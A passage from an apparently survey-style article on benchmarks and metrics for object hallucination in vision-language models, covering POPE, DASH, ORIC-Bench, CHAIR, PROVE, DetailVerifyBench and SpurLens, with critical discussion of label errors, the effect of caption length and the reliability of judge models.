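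Relabelling doesn't make the test hard again. Many of the models are right on more than 90% of both the present and the absent objects, and as models make fewer errors, faulty labels account for a larger share of those that remain. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked the 137 false alarms that the original PaliGemma produced on POPE's 4,500 questions about absent objects. The object was in the picture in 35 of them, and another 31 were ambiguous, so nearly half of the apparent hallucinations were not clear errors.

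### Searching the web for hallucinations

POPE starts from a small set of images and picks objects to ask about. DASH instead starts from an object and searches ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for pictures in which a given model reports that object by mistake. It produces its search queries in two ways.

To produce text queries, the language model Llama 3.1-70B generates 50 descriptions of scenes that often accompany the object but don't contain it or any of its parts. For a fire engine, one example is "Firefighters conducting a training drill". These queries are based on a language model's predictions of what will be misleading, and they are the same whichever vision-language model is being tested.

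For image queries, an image generator turns the same 50 descriptions into pictures, and an optimiser then alters the generator's input C to minimise

L(C) = −log p("yes" | image, question) − log(1 − d),

where p is the probability that the vision-language model answers "yes" to "Can you see a … in this image?" and d is the confidence of a separate object detector that the object is there. The first term becomes small when the model is sure of its "yes". The second keeps the optimiser from simply drawing the object, since that would raise d. Changing the generator's input instead of individual pixels keeps the pictures natural, because direct changes to pixels tend to produce noise that fools the model but never occurs in photographs. After 25 steps, the picture with the lowest loss becomes the query.

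The rest of the search uses real images only:

1. For each of the 50 queries, retrieve the 20 most similar images, which makes 1,000 per object.
2. Keep those for which the model answers "yes" while the detector's confidence is no higher than 0.1.
3. For each image kept, retrieve 50 similar ones, leave out near-duplicates and apply the same filter.
4. Group the surviving images into clusters by similarity.

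The third step tests whether an error is systematic. A model might get a single picture wrong by accident, but errors on fifty similar pictures suggest that it has learned something wrong.

Augustin and colleagues ran the search for 380 kinds of object on PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, and found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters. Image queries supplied nearly two thirds of the images and led to more surprising errors than text queries. Text queries led to predictable associations, such as a cello reported in pictures of sheet music. With image queries, PaliGemma reported a leopard in pictures of beads, an apple in pictures of colourful rubber boots and a sausage in pictures of baobab trees. One LLaVA-NeXT model reported a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs. Language may explain some of these errors. For example, PaliGemma reported a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in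 many mountain landscapes, and several American mountains are called Ptarmigan Peak. Augustin and colleagues did not test such explanations, and the association between frogs and dams remains unexplained.

The total of 950,000 shows that such images are plentiful on the web, but it isn't an error rate. A longer search would have found more, and the total doesn't measure how often a user would encounter one.

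Because no person checks the images, the result also depends on the detector. Augustin and colleagues looked at ten images per object for PaliGemma, 3,800 in all, and found that 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. Label errors were far more common among PaliGemma's false alarms on POPE. But the detector's mistakes were concentrated in a few kinds of object. It did not count vans as cars, for example, and overlooked plush mice, so some clusters may be unusable even though the total is reliable. Detector errors can also hide hallucinations, because the filter discards an image if the detector and the model both mistake the same thing for a leopard.

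A more serious limit is that the results can depend on how the question is worded. The researchers asked about the images again in eleven wordings. The two LLaVA-NeXT models still answered "yes" about 80% of the time on average. PaliGemma answered "yes" for 87% of its images when the question was "Can a leopard be seen in the image?" but for only 31% when it was "Is leopard in the image?", the wording Google had used to train it. Training on this kind of task evidently reduced the errors, but much less so when the question was worded differently. The familiar wording may also simply make PaliGemma say "no" more often. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because all the images lacked the object.

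### From one model's errors to a benchmark

Many of the images also caused false alarms in other models. The average false-alarm rate was 60% for a Prismatic model with a CLIP vision encoder, 43% for one with the same language model and a SigLIP encoder, 18–19% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Llama 3.2. Part of the difference between the two encoders comes from yes bias, since the CLIP model also recognised more of the objects that were present (83% against 77%). A weaker yes bias doesn't explain Qwen2-VL's low rate, since it recognised 85% of those objects.

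For a benchmark called DASH-B, Augustin and colleagues selected images that fooled both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2. Two people confirmed that the object was missing, which left 1,341 images for 70 kinds of object, and the researchers added as many images that did contain the object. The table compares false-alarm rates on DASH-B with those from the POPE counts above:

| Model | POPE, random | POPE, co-occurring | DASH-B |
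|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 0.7% | 4.3% | 59.1% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 0.8% | 7.5% | 49.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 1.3% | 6.9% | 39.8% |
| Ovis2-8B | 1.5% | 8.8% | 55.2% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 4.0% | 24.1% | 42.7% |

The best model they tested was GPT-4o-mini, with an accuracy of 86.3% and a false-alarm rate of about 23%.

High error rates are expected on DASH-B because its images were chosen for fooling two strong models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2. The benchmark leaves out these two models, which would by construction fail every question about an absent object. Models that share their training data or design are probably also at a disadvantage. The ranking of the models is more informative than their error rates. PaliGemma2-3B had the fewest false alarms on POPE and the most on DASH-B, while InternVL2.5-26B went from the most to the second fewest. A low false-alarm rate on POPE's 80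 familiar kinds of object evidently does not guarantee a low rate on less familiar ones, although the two tests also word their questions differently.

Augustin and colleagues then fine-tuned PaliGemma on 200 misleading images and 400 images of the real object for each kind of object, excluding the DASH-B images. Its false-alarm rate on DASH-B fell from 73.6% to 54.1%. Its accuracy rose to 68.0%, but the paper gives the untuned model's accuracy as 56.4% in one place and 62.0% in another. These figures imply recalls of 86.4% and 97.7%, respectively. The tuned model's recall was 90.0%, so the training either improved recall or lowered it by making the model say "no" too readily.

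Other results suggest that the tuned model did learn to distinguish the cases better. On clusters it had not trained on, it correctly answered "no" for 57.6% of the images, all of which it had previously gotten wrong. Its recall on ordinary photographs rose from 81.1% to 85.1%. An earlier run used different positive examples (pictures of the real objects) and corrected the answers for 77.7% of the unseen images, but recall fell to 76.0%. The choice of positive examples therefore determined whether misses increased as false alarms fell. Accuracy on POPE dropped from 87.2% to 86.4%, and captions and general question answering also got slightly worse.

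### Objects that do not fit the scene

POPE and DASH mainly test for false alarms. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) also tests for misses, on the theory that both errors come from a conflict between the object and its surroundings. The paper divides an image into the region where the object would be and the context around it. If the region gives only weak evidence, the model can answer from the context instead. For example, a model reports a nonexistent ball on a baseball field or overlooks a train in an office.

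Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. If the evidence in the region and the context are independent, given whether the object is present, then

odds of presence = (odds given the context) × (strength of the evidence in the region).

Suppose that nine out of ten such baseball scenes contain a ball, which gives odds of 9 to 1 from context alone. If the region is three times as likely to look as it does when there is no ball, the combined odds are 9 × 1/3, or 3 to 1 in favour of a ball. An ideal observer would therefore answer "yes" in all such cases and be right three times out of four. On a test that includes only the cases without a ball, the same observer would score zero. A low score on such a test therefore proves a fault only if the image contains enough evidence to show whether a ball is present.

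To isolate the effect of context, Li, Ling and colleagues took 50 questions from POPE and changed the object while keeping the image and the correct answer. For an image of a baseball field, they replaced "Is there a baseball bat in the image?" with a question about a vehicle that was also in the picture. For a country scene with a cow, they replaced a question about an absent truck with one about an absent sheep. Four models (GPT-5, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3-9B and Janus-Pro-7B) had macro F1 scores of 96–100% on the original questions and 58–61% on the changed ones.

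With 50 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, but the fall is much too large to be chance. Its cause is less certain, because the swap changes both how well the object fits the scene and how hard it is to recognise. A vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be harder to make out than a bat in a player's hands, and a cow looks more like a sheep than like a truck. The researchers argue that visual difficulty can't explain the fall because the images were the same, but the objects were different. Other benchmarks, such as DO-Bench and Causal-HalBench, are designed to separate the effect of the scene from that of visual difficulty.

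### A benchmark of unlikely and missing objects

ORIC-Bench extends this idea to 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO images. To find present objects that don't fit, the researchers sort the objects in an image by the area they cover. They give GPT-5 the names of the larger half, without the image, and ask whether each object from the smaller half is likely to be there too. Objects that get a "no" become candidates. To find absent objects that do fit, they take the image most similar to the original and choose the objects missing from the original whose names CLIP matches best with the similar image.

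Of 18 vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest macro F1 at 79.6%, followed by GPT-5 at 78.6%. On POPE, they scored 88.0% and 88.6%. Both made more misses than false alarms, the opposite of the yes bias of 2023. Qwen3-VL missed 25% of the objects that were present and reported 15% of those that were absent, while GPT-5 missed 29% and reported about 13%.

Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered "no" to every question on both POPE and ORIC-Bench. This is probably an artefact of how the test was run, because the instruction-tuned version of the model recognised 80% of present objects in the DASH experiments.

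When Li, Ling and colleagues chose absent objects at random, GPT-5 wrongly answered yes for 4% of them, compared with 16% of those chosen with CLIP. Its recall was 82% for present objects chosen at random and 72% for those it had rated unlikely. Surroundings that suggest an object thus quadrupled the false-alarm rate, although CLIP may also select an object because something in the picture looks like it, such as a microwave when the picture shows an oven.

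The present objects raise another objection, because the procedure takes them from the smaller half. Small objects make up 44.8% of those in ORIC-Bench and 27.6% of those in POPE, and they are harder to recognise in any scene. The recall figures by size allow a rough correction:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of objects in POPE | 27.6% | 34.9% | 37.4% |
| Share of objects in ORIC-Bench | 44.8% | 41.2% | 14.0% |
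| Qwen3-VL-8B, recall on POPE | 80.0% | 89.7% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, recall on ORIC-Bench | 70.0% | 77.7% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5, recall on POPE | 78.2% | 88.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5, recall on ORIC-Bench | 67.9% | 71.7% | 84.3% |

Qwen3-VL's recall is about 89% on POPE and about 75% on ORIC-Bench. If POPE had ORIC-Bench's mix of object sizes, recall on it would be about 86%, so size accounts for about 3 of the 14 points. For GPT-5, it accounts for about 3 of 16. This correction for size is probably too small, because the size classes are broad and the objects in ORIC-Bench may be smaller or more hidden within each class. But recall on large objects also falls by 10 to 11 points, so size is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

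Wrong labels could have the same effect as context, since an object that the annotators marked by mistake will often look out of place. But Li, Ling and colleagues rejected only six of the 300 questions they checked by hand. They also had people give new answers to 200 questions. Scored against those answers, Qwen3-VL had a macro F1 of 78.6%, close to the original result. People can evidently settle nearly all the questions from the images, so the models' errors are not just the unlucky guesses of an ideal observer.

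### Training on 600 difficult questions

Li, Ling and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions of this type, half of them about present objects, from COCO images outside the test. They used reinforcement learning. For each question the model writes eight answers with its reasoning, and each answer earns one point for being correct and another for following the required format. The training then compares each answer's reward r with the others in the group:

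advantage = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, the advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing.

Macro F1 on ORIC-Bench rose from 79.6% to 82.8%. False alarms fell from 15.3% to 10.2%, while recall rose slightly, from 74.6% to 75.9%. The model got somewhat better at telling present objects from absent ones, since just answering "no" more often would have lowered recall. It still missed nearly a quarter of the present objects.

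The evidence that this carries over to other tests is weak. The score rose from 87.5% to 90.5% on questions from AMBER, which cover objects, their properties and their relations, and from 69.4% to 69.8% on HallusionBench, which contains charts and visual illusions. Only 200 questions were used from each benchmark, so the gain on AMBER is about six questions.

### Several images at once

People often give a model several pictures at once, such as the pages of a report or photographs of a house. Min, Kim and colleagues test for object hallucination in this setting in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, using 3,484 questions about 11,732 images. Their benchmark, MIOH, includes yes-or-no questions, such as whether any of the images contains a surfboard, and other kinds, such as which object appears in all of them or which picture shows exactly three zebras.

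The best of 29 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 64.4% correctly, followed by GPT-5 with 63.1%. The average was 36.1%. These totals are a poor measure of object hallucination because they also cover counting, position, and attributes such as colour. A model that counts four zebras where there are three hasn't invented an object in POPE's sense. GPT-5 scored 78.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.4% on questions about presence alone, but 49.1% and 57.5% on counting.

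The presence questions come in four versions, which make it possible to compare sources of difficulty:

| | Easy | Misleading context | Small or partly hidden object | More images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.4% | 88.6% | 78.4% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.0% | 81.5% | 80.7% | 56.4% |
| Average of all models | 62.4% | 51.9% | 51.5% | 30.0% |

In misleading contexts, the object is absent but usually appears with something in the picture. These contexts lowered GPT-5's score by less than three points, far less than ORIC-Bench would suggest, while small or hidden objects lowered it by 13. The difference from ORIC-Bench may come from how the researchers picked the objects or from the multiple-choice format. Still, the results suggest that context influences the strongest models less than ORIC-Bench alone implies, and that poor visibility deserves at least as much attention.

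The largest drop occurs as the number of images increases, up to a maximum of ten. Some of this drop would occur even if the model treated each image exactly as it would on its own. If the model has a false-alarm rate of f for each image and its errors are independent, the chance that it correctly finds no surfboard in n images is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 5% and eight images, this is 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

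Min and colleagues tested whether accumulated errors were the full explanation. They asked models about all the images together, then about each image separately, and combined the separate answers by rule. Errors can accumulate just as easily across the separate questions, yet every model in the comparison did better with them. Handling several images together therefore adds further errors, perhaps because the model assigns objects to the wrong images. Asking about one image at a time may avoid these errors, though it requires more calls to the model.

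### Later models, larger models and rarer objects

False alarms on POPE have fallen sharply. In 2023, LLaVA answered "yes" for 98% of the absent objects that often co-occur with those in the image. For the three LLaVA-NeXT models that Neuhaus and Hein tested in 2025, the rate was 17–22%, and across all 17 models they tested it ranged from 4% to 34%. The early models' tendency to answer "yes" to almost everything was evidently not inherent in their design. The newest models in the tests described here, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL, also date from 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may have different error rates.

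Model size alone seems to have had little effect. Qwen2-VL hallucinated on 19% of the DASH images with 7 billion parameters and on 18% with 72 billion, and both versions had the same recall. In the InternVL2.5 series, the false-alarm rate on DASH-B was 53% at 8 billion parameters, 43% at 26 billion, 45% at 38 billion and 50% at 78 billion.

The number of training examples of an object may matter more. Augustin and colleagues ran their search on objects of different frequency in OpenImages, a large labelled collection that PaliGemma had been trained to answer questions about. They found an average of 506 misleading images for each of the rarest objects, and far fewer for common objects with tens of thousands of training examples. The LLaVA-NeXT models showed the same pattern without having been trained on OpenImages, perhaps because objects that are rare there are also rare in other collections.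 If so, more examples of an object should reduce false alarms about it, but some objects will always have few examples.

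## Measuring hallucination in free descriptions

A yes-or-no test such as POPE covers only the objects that the evaluator asks about. When a user asks for a description, the model's output can mention any object, and its earlier words can lead to an error, as with the fork in the broccoli caption. The model may therefore describe a fork even if it would correctly answer "no" when asked whether the image contains one.

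*THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model, asked directly, correctly answered that a picture from a fruit shop contained no apple and no orange. When asked to describe the same picture in detail, the model placed apples on the left and oranges in the middle. Such contradictions may be rare, since the two models that Li, Du and colleagues (2023) checked hardly ever mentioned an object in a caption after denying it was there.

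Good results on yes-or-no questions don't guarantee good results on free descriptions, or vice versa. Kaul and colleagues ranked 11 models by POPE and by the accuracy of their descriptions, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.2. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. But from LLaVA-1.3 to LLaVA-1.5, F1 on POPE rose from 73% to 86%, while the share of described objects that were actually in the image fell from 80% to 70%. LLaVA-1.3 had a strong bias toward answering "yes", with a false-alarm rate of about 71% on POPE. Removing that bias raises the POPE score but doesn't necessarily improve descriptions, which don't involve yes-or-no questions.

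### The two CHAIR scores

The oldest measure for descriptions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It has two versions, one per mention and one per caption:

CHAIRᵢ = mentions of absent objects / all mentions of objects

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one absent object / all captions

A program looks up each word of the caption in a list of synonyms for COCO's 80 kinds of object, so that "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if the COCO annotators marked it or if people mentioned it in their own captions of the image. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both sources, because people leave many objects out of captions, and the annotators marked dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call "tables".

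A hypothetical caption reads, "A woman sits on a bench with a borzoi at her feet, a cup in her hand and a bicycle behind her." The photograph shows the woman, the bench and the cup, but no dog or bicycle. In this example, the synonym list lacks "borzoi", a breed of dog, and the annotators and caption writers all overlooked the cup.

| Mention | In the photograph? | How CHAIR counts it |
|---|---|---|
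| woman | yes | present (person) |
| bench | yes | present |
| borzoi | no | not counted |
| cup | yes | absent |
| bicycle | no | absent |

CHAIR finds four mentions and counts two as absent, so CHAIRᵢ is 2/4, or 50%. The correct figure is 2/5, or 40%. CHAIR gets the number of errors right only by coincidence, since it misses the hallucinated borzoi and wrongly counts the cup as absent. The caption counts as hallucinated under CHAIRₛ either way, because it mentions the bicycle.

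Matching single words causes other mistakes. Kaul and colleagues found that CHAIR counts a "toilet seat" as a chair, and that it counted "customers" as people in a sentence about how appealing a fruit display would be to them. They estimate that about 9% of the hallucinations CHAIR reports are false positives. The limit of 80 kinds of object is easier to remove. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes a later measure, ALOHa, which uses a language model to pick out the objects in a caption and then pairs them with the reference objects closest in meaning. It could match a borzoi with a dog without a list of breeds.

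### Longer captions contain more errors

The more objects a caption mentions, the more likely it is to contain an error. If a share e of the mentions is wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n mentions is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 3%, a caption that mentions 5 objects has a 14% chance of an error, and one that mentions 20 has a 46% chance. Going from 5 to 20 mentions would therefore more than triple CHAIRₛ, even though the model was just as reliable on each object.

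Real models often get less reliable as well. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, had LLaVA-1.5 describe the same 400 COCO images under three limits on length:

| Limit in tokens | Average words | CHAIRᵢ | CHAIRₛ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 | 10.7% | 28.0% |
| 80 | 60.8 | 13.8% | 36.5% |
| 128 | 84.2 | 17.9% | 51.3% |

CHAIRᵢ would have stayed the same if the error rate had been constant. If the number of mentions grew in proportion to the number of words, about 28% of the mentions added between the shortest and longest captions were wrong. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) also found more errors late in responses, but suggests that the underlying cause is the context rather than length itself.

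However, errors do not always keep rising to the end of a caption. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had six models from the Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA families describe 198 images. They split a detailed human caption of each image into single claims, then used a language model to check which claims each sentence of a model-written caption supported or contradicted. Sentences that did neither counted as generic; a typical one describes the atmosphere as calm and pleasant. On average, the share of contradicting sentences was about 37% in the first quarter of a caption, 47% in the middle half and 39% in the last quarter. The share of generic sentences changed more, rising from 10% in the first quarter to 28% in the last. Because the check used the human caption rather than the image, some "contradictions" may be errors in the human caption, and some generic sentences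 may be correct details that the human writer left out.

### Reporting coverage beside the errors

A model can get a good CHAIR score by writing very little. Kaul and colleagues point out that a model could name one real object in one image, write "A natural scene" for every other image, and score a perfect 0%. Evaluators therefore also have to report how many of the real objects the captions mention.

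Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, built this into their test. They annotated 1,004 images with 337 kinds of object, including parts of the background such as the floor, and asked each model to describe every image. The results of four of their nine models show why one number isn't enough:

| Model | Mentions of absent objects | Captions with an absent object | Real objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
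| GPT-4V | 4.6% | 30.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5% | 23.6% | 49.4% |
| CogVLM | 5.6% | 23.6% | 57.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6% | 65.3% | 63.0% |

GPT-4V had the lowest share of wrong mentions but more faulty captions than Qwen-VL or CogVLM, probably because it mentioned more objects. MiniGPT-4 covered nearly as much as GPT-4V, but its share of wrong mentions was about three times as high, so high coverage doesn't require a high error rate. When the researchers cut the captions off at different lengths, coverage and errors rose together. This suggests it would be fairer to cut each model's captions where they reach the same coverage and compare the errors up to that point.

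A change that only shortens captions can look like better vision when CHAIR is the only measure. Sandhu and colleagues adjusted LLaVA-1.5 to hallucinate less and lowered CHAIRₛ from 37% to 23%, but the captions also shrank from 61 words to 30 and covered 70% of the real objects instead of 78%. The adjusted model still stopped earlier when both versions had the same token limit. At 64 tokens, it had a CHAIRₛ of 21.5% with 28-word captions, while the original had 28% with 49.5-word captions. For this reason, *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall and word count beside both CHAIR scores.

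Word count is also a poor measure of detail, as the generic endings show. *When More Words Say Less* (2026) measures specificity separately from length. When a language model made one detail false in each of 37 accurate captions, their average specificity rank worsened from 17 to 31. According to the paper, the measure still can't replace a check for hallucinations.

### Language models as judges

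A list of synonyms can't show whether a sentence means that an object is in the picture, so most later methods use a language model to decide. In THRONE, a language model acts as the judge. It reads a description and answers questions such as "Is there a banana in this image?" for all 80 COCO objects, which gives 400,000 answers per judge and wording across 5,000 images. Kaul and colleagues used three small judges and three wordings, and counted a result only if all nine answers agreed. This reduced the share of false reports from about 9% with CHAIR to 4%. Roughly a fifth of the objects described by the best models, which date from 2023 and 2024, were absent from the image.

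Judge models can contradict one another, and a single judge can change its answer when the same question is worded differently. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a judge with three billion parameters compared claims about video frames with captions of the frames. Under a strict prompt, it rejected all 40 claims, including one because it said "squirrel" where the caption said "squirrel character". Under a softer prompt, it accepted all 40. Larger judges are presumably more consistent, but an evaluator can't assume that a judge's threshold is reasonable without checking its verdicts against people's.

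Judges can also favour longer answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) cites research showing this and notes that the bias affects any image test that relies on such a judge. This bias would make the length problem worse, because the judge would be most lenient with the captions that have the most room for errors.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a low error rate. Let r be the true share of false claims, s the share of false claims that the judge catches and f the share of true claims that it wrongly rejects. The judge then reports

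r × s + (1 − r) × f.

Suppose that 3% of claims are false, and that the judge catches 80% of them but wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. The judge will then mark 7.3% of all claims as false, and about two thirds of those will actually be true. The better the model under test, the larger the share of reported errors that are the judge's own mistakes. People can check a sample of the verdicts to estimate how often the judge catches false claims and how often it rejects true ones. The evaluator can then use these two rates to calculate the true share of false claims.

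### Checking answers against a scene graph

Some of a judge's errors come from the text it is given. *Trust but Verify*, by Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, describes a picture of four labradoodle puppies with the reference caption "four puppies placed on a light blue rug". A model that answers "There are four labradoodle puppies" is right, but a judge that sees only the caption can mark the answer down because the caption doesn't mention the breed.

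The PROVE benchmark, presented at ICCV 2025, uses much richer references, starting with 5,000 images whose human-written captions average 136 words. A language model had turned each caption into a scene graph, a structured list of the objects, their properties and their relations, with about 41 entries per image. Another model, GPT-4o, then wrote questions and answers, each with a short program that looks up the answer in the graph. The researchers dropped every question whose program failed or returned an answer different from GPT-4o's. Further filtering left 10,600 questions. In a sample of 170, people judged 98% of the answers correct.

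The programs check only the benchmark's own questions and answers. To score a model's response, PROVE breaks it into entries of the same kind and computes

helpfulness = entries of the correct answer that the response contains / all entries of the correct answer,

truthfulness = entries of the response that fit the graph or the image / all entries of the response.

The helpfulness score excludes anything the question already reveals. PROVE decides whether an entry fits by measuring how similar its meaning is to that of entries in the graph, and by having a separate vision model check it against the image.

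GPT-4o was the most helpful of 12 models, scoring 57.9% on helpfulness and 85.7% on truthfulness. LLaVA-1.5-7B was the most truthful, at 87.3%, but scored 50.5% on helpfulness. GPT-4o's truthfulness was 2.6 points lower than LLaVA's on requests for a description and one point lower on more specific questions. This is consistent with models making more errors when they say more.

Prabhu and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that more helpful models often hallucinate more. Helpfulness and truthfulness were nearly unrelated across the 12 models, with a correlation of 0.1. Without Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that did badly on both, the correlation is about −0.25. Truthfulness also ranged only from 82% to 87%, while the measure overestimates it by 11% on average, mostly because of errors by the vision model. If that error varied even slightly between models, it could change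 their ranking.

PROVE's scores agreed with human ratings better than those of the ordinary judges. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.81 for helpfulness and 0.57 for truthfulness, compared with 0.58 and 0.30 for GPT-4o-mini as a judge. But PROVE relies on similarity in meaning, which is a crude test for numbers. In one published example, GPT-4o reads a pocket watch showing 8:30 as 10:10, yet its answer gets 73.7 for helpfulness.

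### Marking the wrong words

A score for a whole response doesn't locate the mistakes, so it doesn't help someone correct a long description. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write descriptions of 1,000 images, averaging just over 200 words each. Annotators then corrected every factual error while changing as little of the text as possible. By comparing the two versions, the researchers could mark which tokens were wrong.

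| Images (200 of each) | Average words | Errors | Captions with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes | 148 | 69 | 26% |
| Charts | 197 | 192 | 41% |
| Screenshots | 196 | 274 | 68% |
| Film frames | 214 | 613 | 88% |
| Film posters | 257 | 576 | 90% |

Caption length explains little of this variation. Captions for charts and screenshots were equally long but had very different error rates, and captions for film frames had six times as many errors per word as those for natural scenes. The errors also go well beyond mentions of absent objects. Wrong spatial relations were the most common error for film frames, and misread text was the most common for charts and screenshots.

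The table can also be used to test the assumption that errors are independent. If errors occurred at random, with an average of m per caption, a share e⁻ᵐ of captions would have none. For natural scenes, this predicts that 29% of captions contain an error, close to the actual 26%. For charts, it predicts 62%, but the actual share is 41%, so the errors must be concentrated in fewer captions, perhaps those of the hardest charts. The simple formula for length can therefore overestimate CHAIRₛ.

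These figures suggest a large improvement over older models on everyday photographs. Gemini 3 Pro made about 0.23 errors of any kind per 100 words on natural scenes. By CHAIR's imperfect count, LLaVA-1.5 named an absent object in 51% of its 84-word captions, which is at least 0.6 errors per 100 words from absent objects alone. The two models described different photographs, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues chose images likely to cause errors, so their choice probably didn't favour the newer model.

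DetailVerifyBench mainly tests whether models can find such errors. Each model receives the image and the caption and must copy the caption, putting tags around the wrong words. The largest Qwen3.5 model had the best F1 for the marked tokens, at 0.13, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.12. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.07. This test is stricter than judging whether a sentence is correct, because a model loses points for marking too many words around an error. Still, the largest Qwen3.5 model found only 16% of the wrong tokens. The same prior that leads one model to write something false can evidently lead another to accept it. For example, the caption for one Mac screenshot wrongly listed the Safari icon in the row of icons, where it normally appears, and most models missed the mistake.

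The researchers also made a version with artificial errors, which is cheaper because no one has to mark them. Gemini 3 Flash inserted false details into the corrected captions, and GPT-5.2 tried to find them without seeing the image. The researchers kept only the details it missed. These errors were still much easier to find than real ones, and F1 rose to 0.66 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.45 for GPT-5.4. The models ranked similarly on both versions (correlation 0.86), so artificial errors can help to choose a judge, but they greatly exaggerate how many real errors it will catch. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 0.09 even on the artificial errors, which may reflect trouble with the copying task as much as poor vision.

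### Errors written by people

Tests made from one model's captions go out of date when newer models make different mistakes. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by having people write the mistakes. Their SHEEP dataset contains 1,600 human-written responses and 18,400 from five models, divided equally among Chinese, English, French and Italian. People wrote 400 of the human responses directly, and the team translated each into the other three languages and corrected the translations. The images and questions come from collections meant to provoke errors, with pictures such as a three-legged cat and questions that assume something false.

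For SHEEP, three annotators marked the errors in each response as inventions, wrong descriptions of real things, misread text, miscounts or something else. A claim counts as a hallucination if annotators can't verify it from the image, even if it is true. Wording such as "it looks like" doesn't count, because the researchers consider expressing uncertainty desirable. A cautious model would thus score better on SHEEP than on CHAIR, which counts an absent object even if the caption mentions it tentatively.

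Human-written errors have practical advantages. Writers can supply rare types of error on request, whereas most of the randomly chosen model responses contained no errors. The annotators also agreed more often about the human-written responses. When the researchers instead used Gemma 3 to preselect responses that seemed to contain errors, it flagged many that had none.

However, the human-written errors were easier to classify. With Gemma 3 as the judge, its label matched at least one annotator's for 66% of the human-written responses, but for only 46–57% of those from the five models. The human-written errors may be more obvious than the models' own because the writers deliberately put a single error into each response.

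The human-written responses worked better for comparing judges. Mickus and colleagues scored ten models as judges in each language, and the judges' scores on human-written responses correlated at 0.71 to 0.92 with their scores on responses from the five models. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the ten judges came from only three model families and ranged from 2 to 38 billion parameters. A test can rank such a group fairly well just by separating large models from small ones. Ranking judges of similar size would be harder, as would predicting how many of a new model's errors a judge would miss.

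## Measuring reliance on spurious cues

To test whether a model relies on a suspected cue to detect an object, an evaluator can sort photographs into four groups by whether they contain the object and whether they contain the cue. The evaluator then asks the model whether the object is present and compares how often it answers "yes" in each group. A count of hallucinated objects, whether from yes-or-no questions or descriptions, doesn't show what led the model to report them.

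### The two spurious gaps

The comparison gives one spurious gap for images with the object and another for images without it:

recall gap = P("yes" | object, cue) − P("yes" | object, no cue)

false-alarm gap = P("yes" | no object, cue) − P("yes" | no object, no cue)

In the fire hydrant example from Hosseini and colleagues, Llama-3.2 had a recall gap of 13 points. Their results by object put its false-alarm gap for hydrants and streets at 10.2 points. If this gap and the sevenfold increase in false alarms describe the same comparison, the false-alarm rates are about 12% and 1.7%:

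| | Street | No street |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrant present | 96% "yes" | 83% "yes" |
| Hydrant absent | about 12% "yes" | about 2% "yes" |

An overall score hides most of this gap. If nine in ten photographs of hydrants show a street, Llama's overall recall is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 83%, or 94.7%, only 1.3 points below its recall in streets. The more often a cue appears with the object, the less the photographs without it affect the average.

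The gaps also mean little without the underlying rates. A model that answers "yes" to everything has two gaps of zero, and a model with nearly perfect recall cannot have a large recall gap. When a street is present, Llama finds more of the real hydrants and also reports more that aren't there, much as it would with a lower threshold for "yes".

### How SpurLens finds the cues

Anyone could guess that streets go with hydrants. SpurLens, the method that Hosseini and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, makes such guesses for many objects and tests them without human help:

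1. GPT-4 lists 32 things that often appear in pictures of the object. Further prompts remove candidates that are part of the object (a laptop's screen), hard to locate (sunlight) or easy to mistake for it (a knife, if the object is a fork).
2. An object detector, OWLv2, searches every photograph for the remaining candidates. A photograph's score for a cue is the detector's highest confidence in any region that it labels as the cue, or zero if it finds none.
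3. For each cue, the program takes the K photographs with the highest scores and the K with the lowest, where K is 50 or 100. It asks the model about the object in three wordings and computes the gap between the two groups.
4. For each object, it keeps the cue with the largest gap, and then averages these gaps over all objects.

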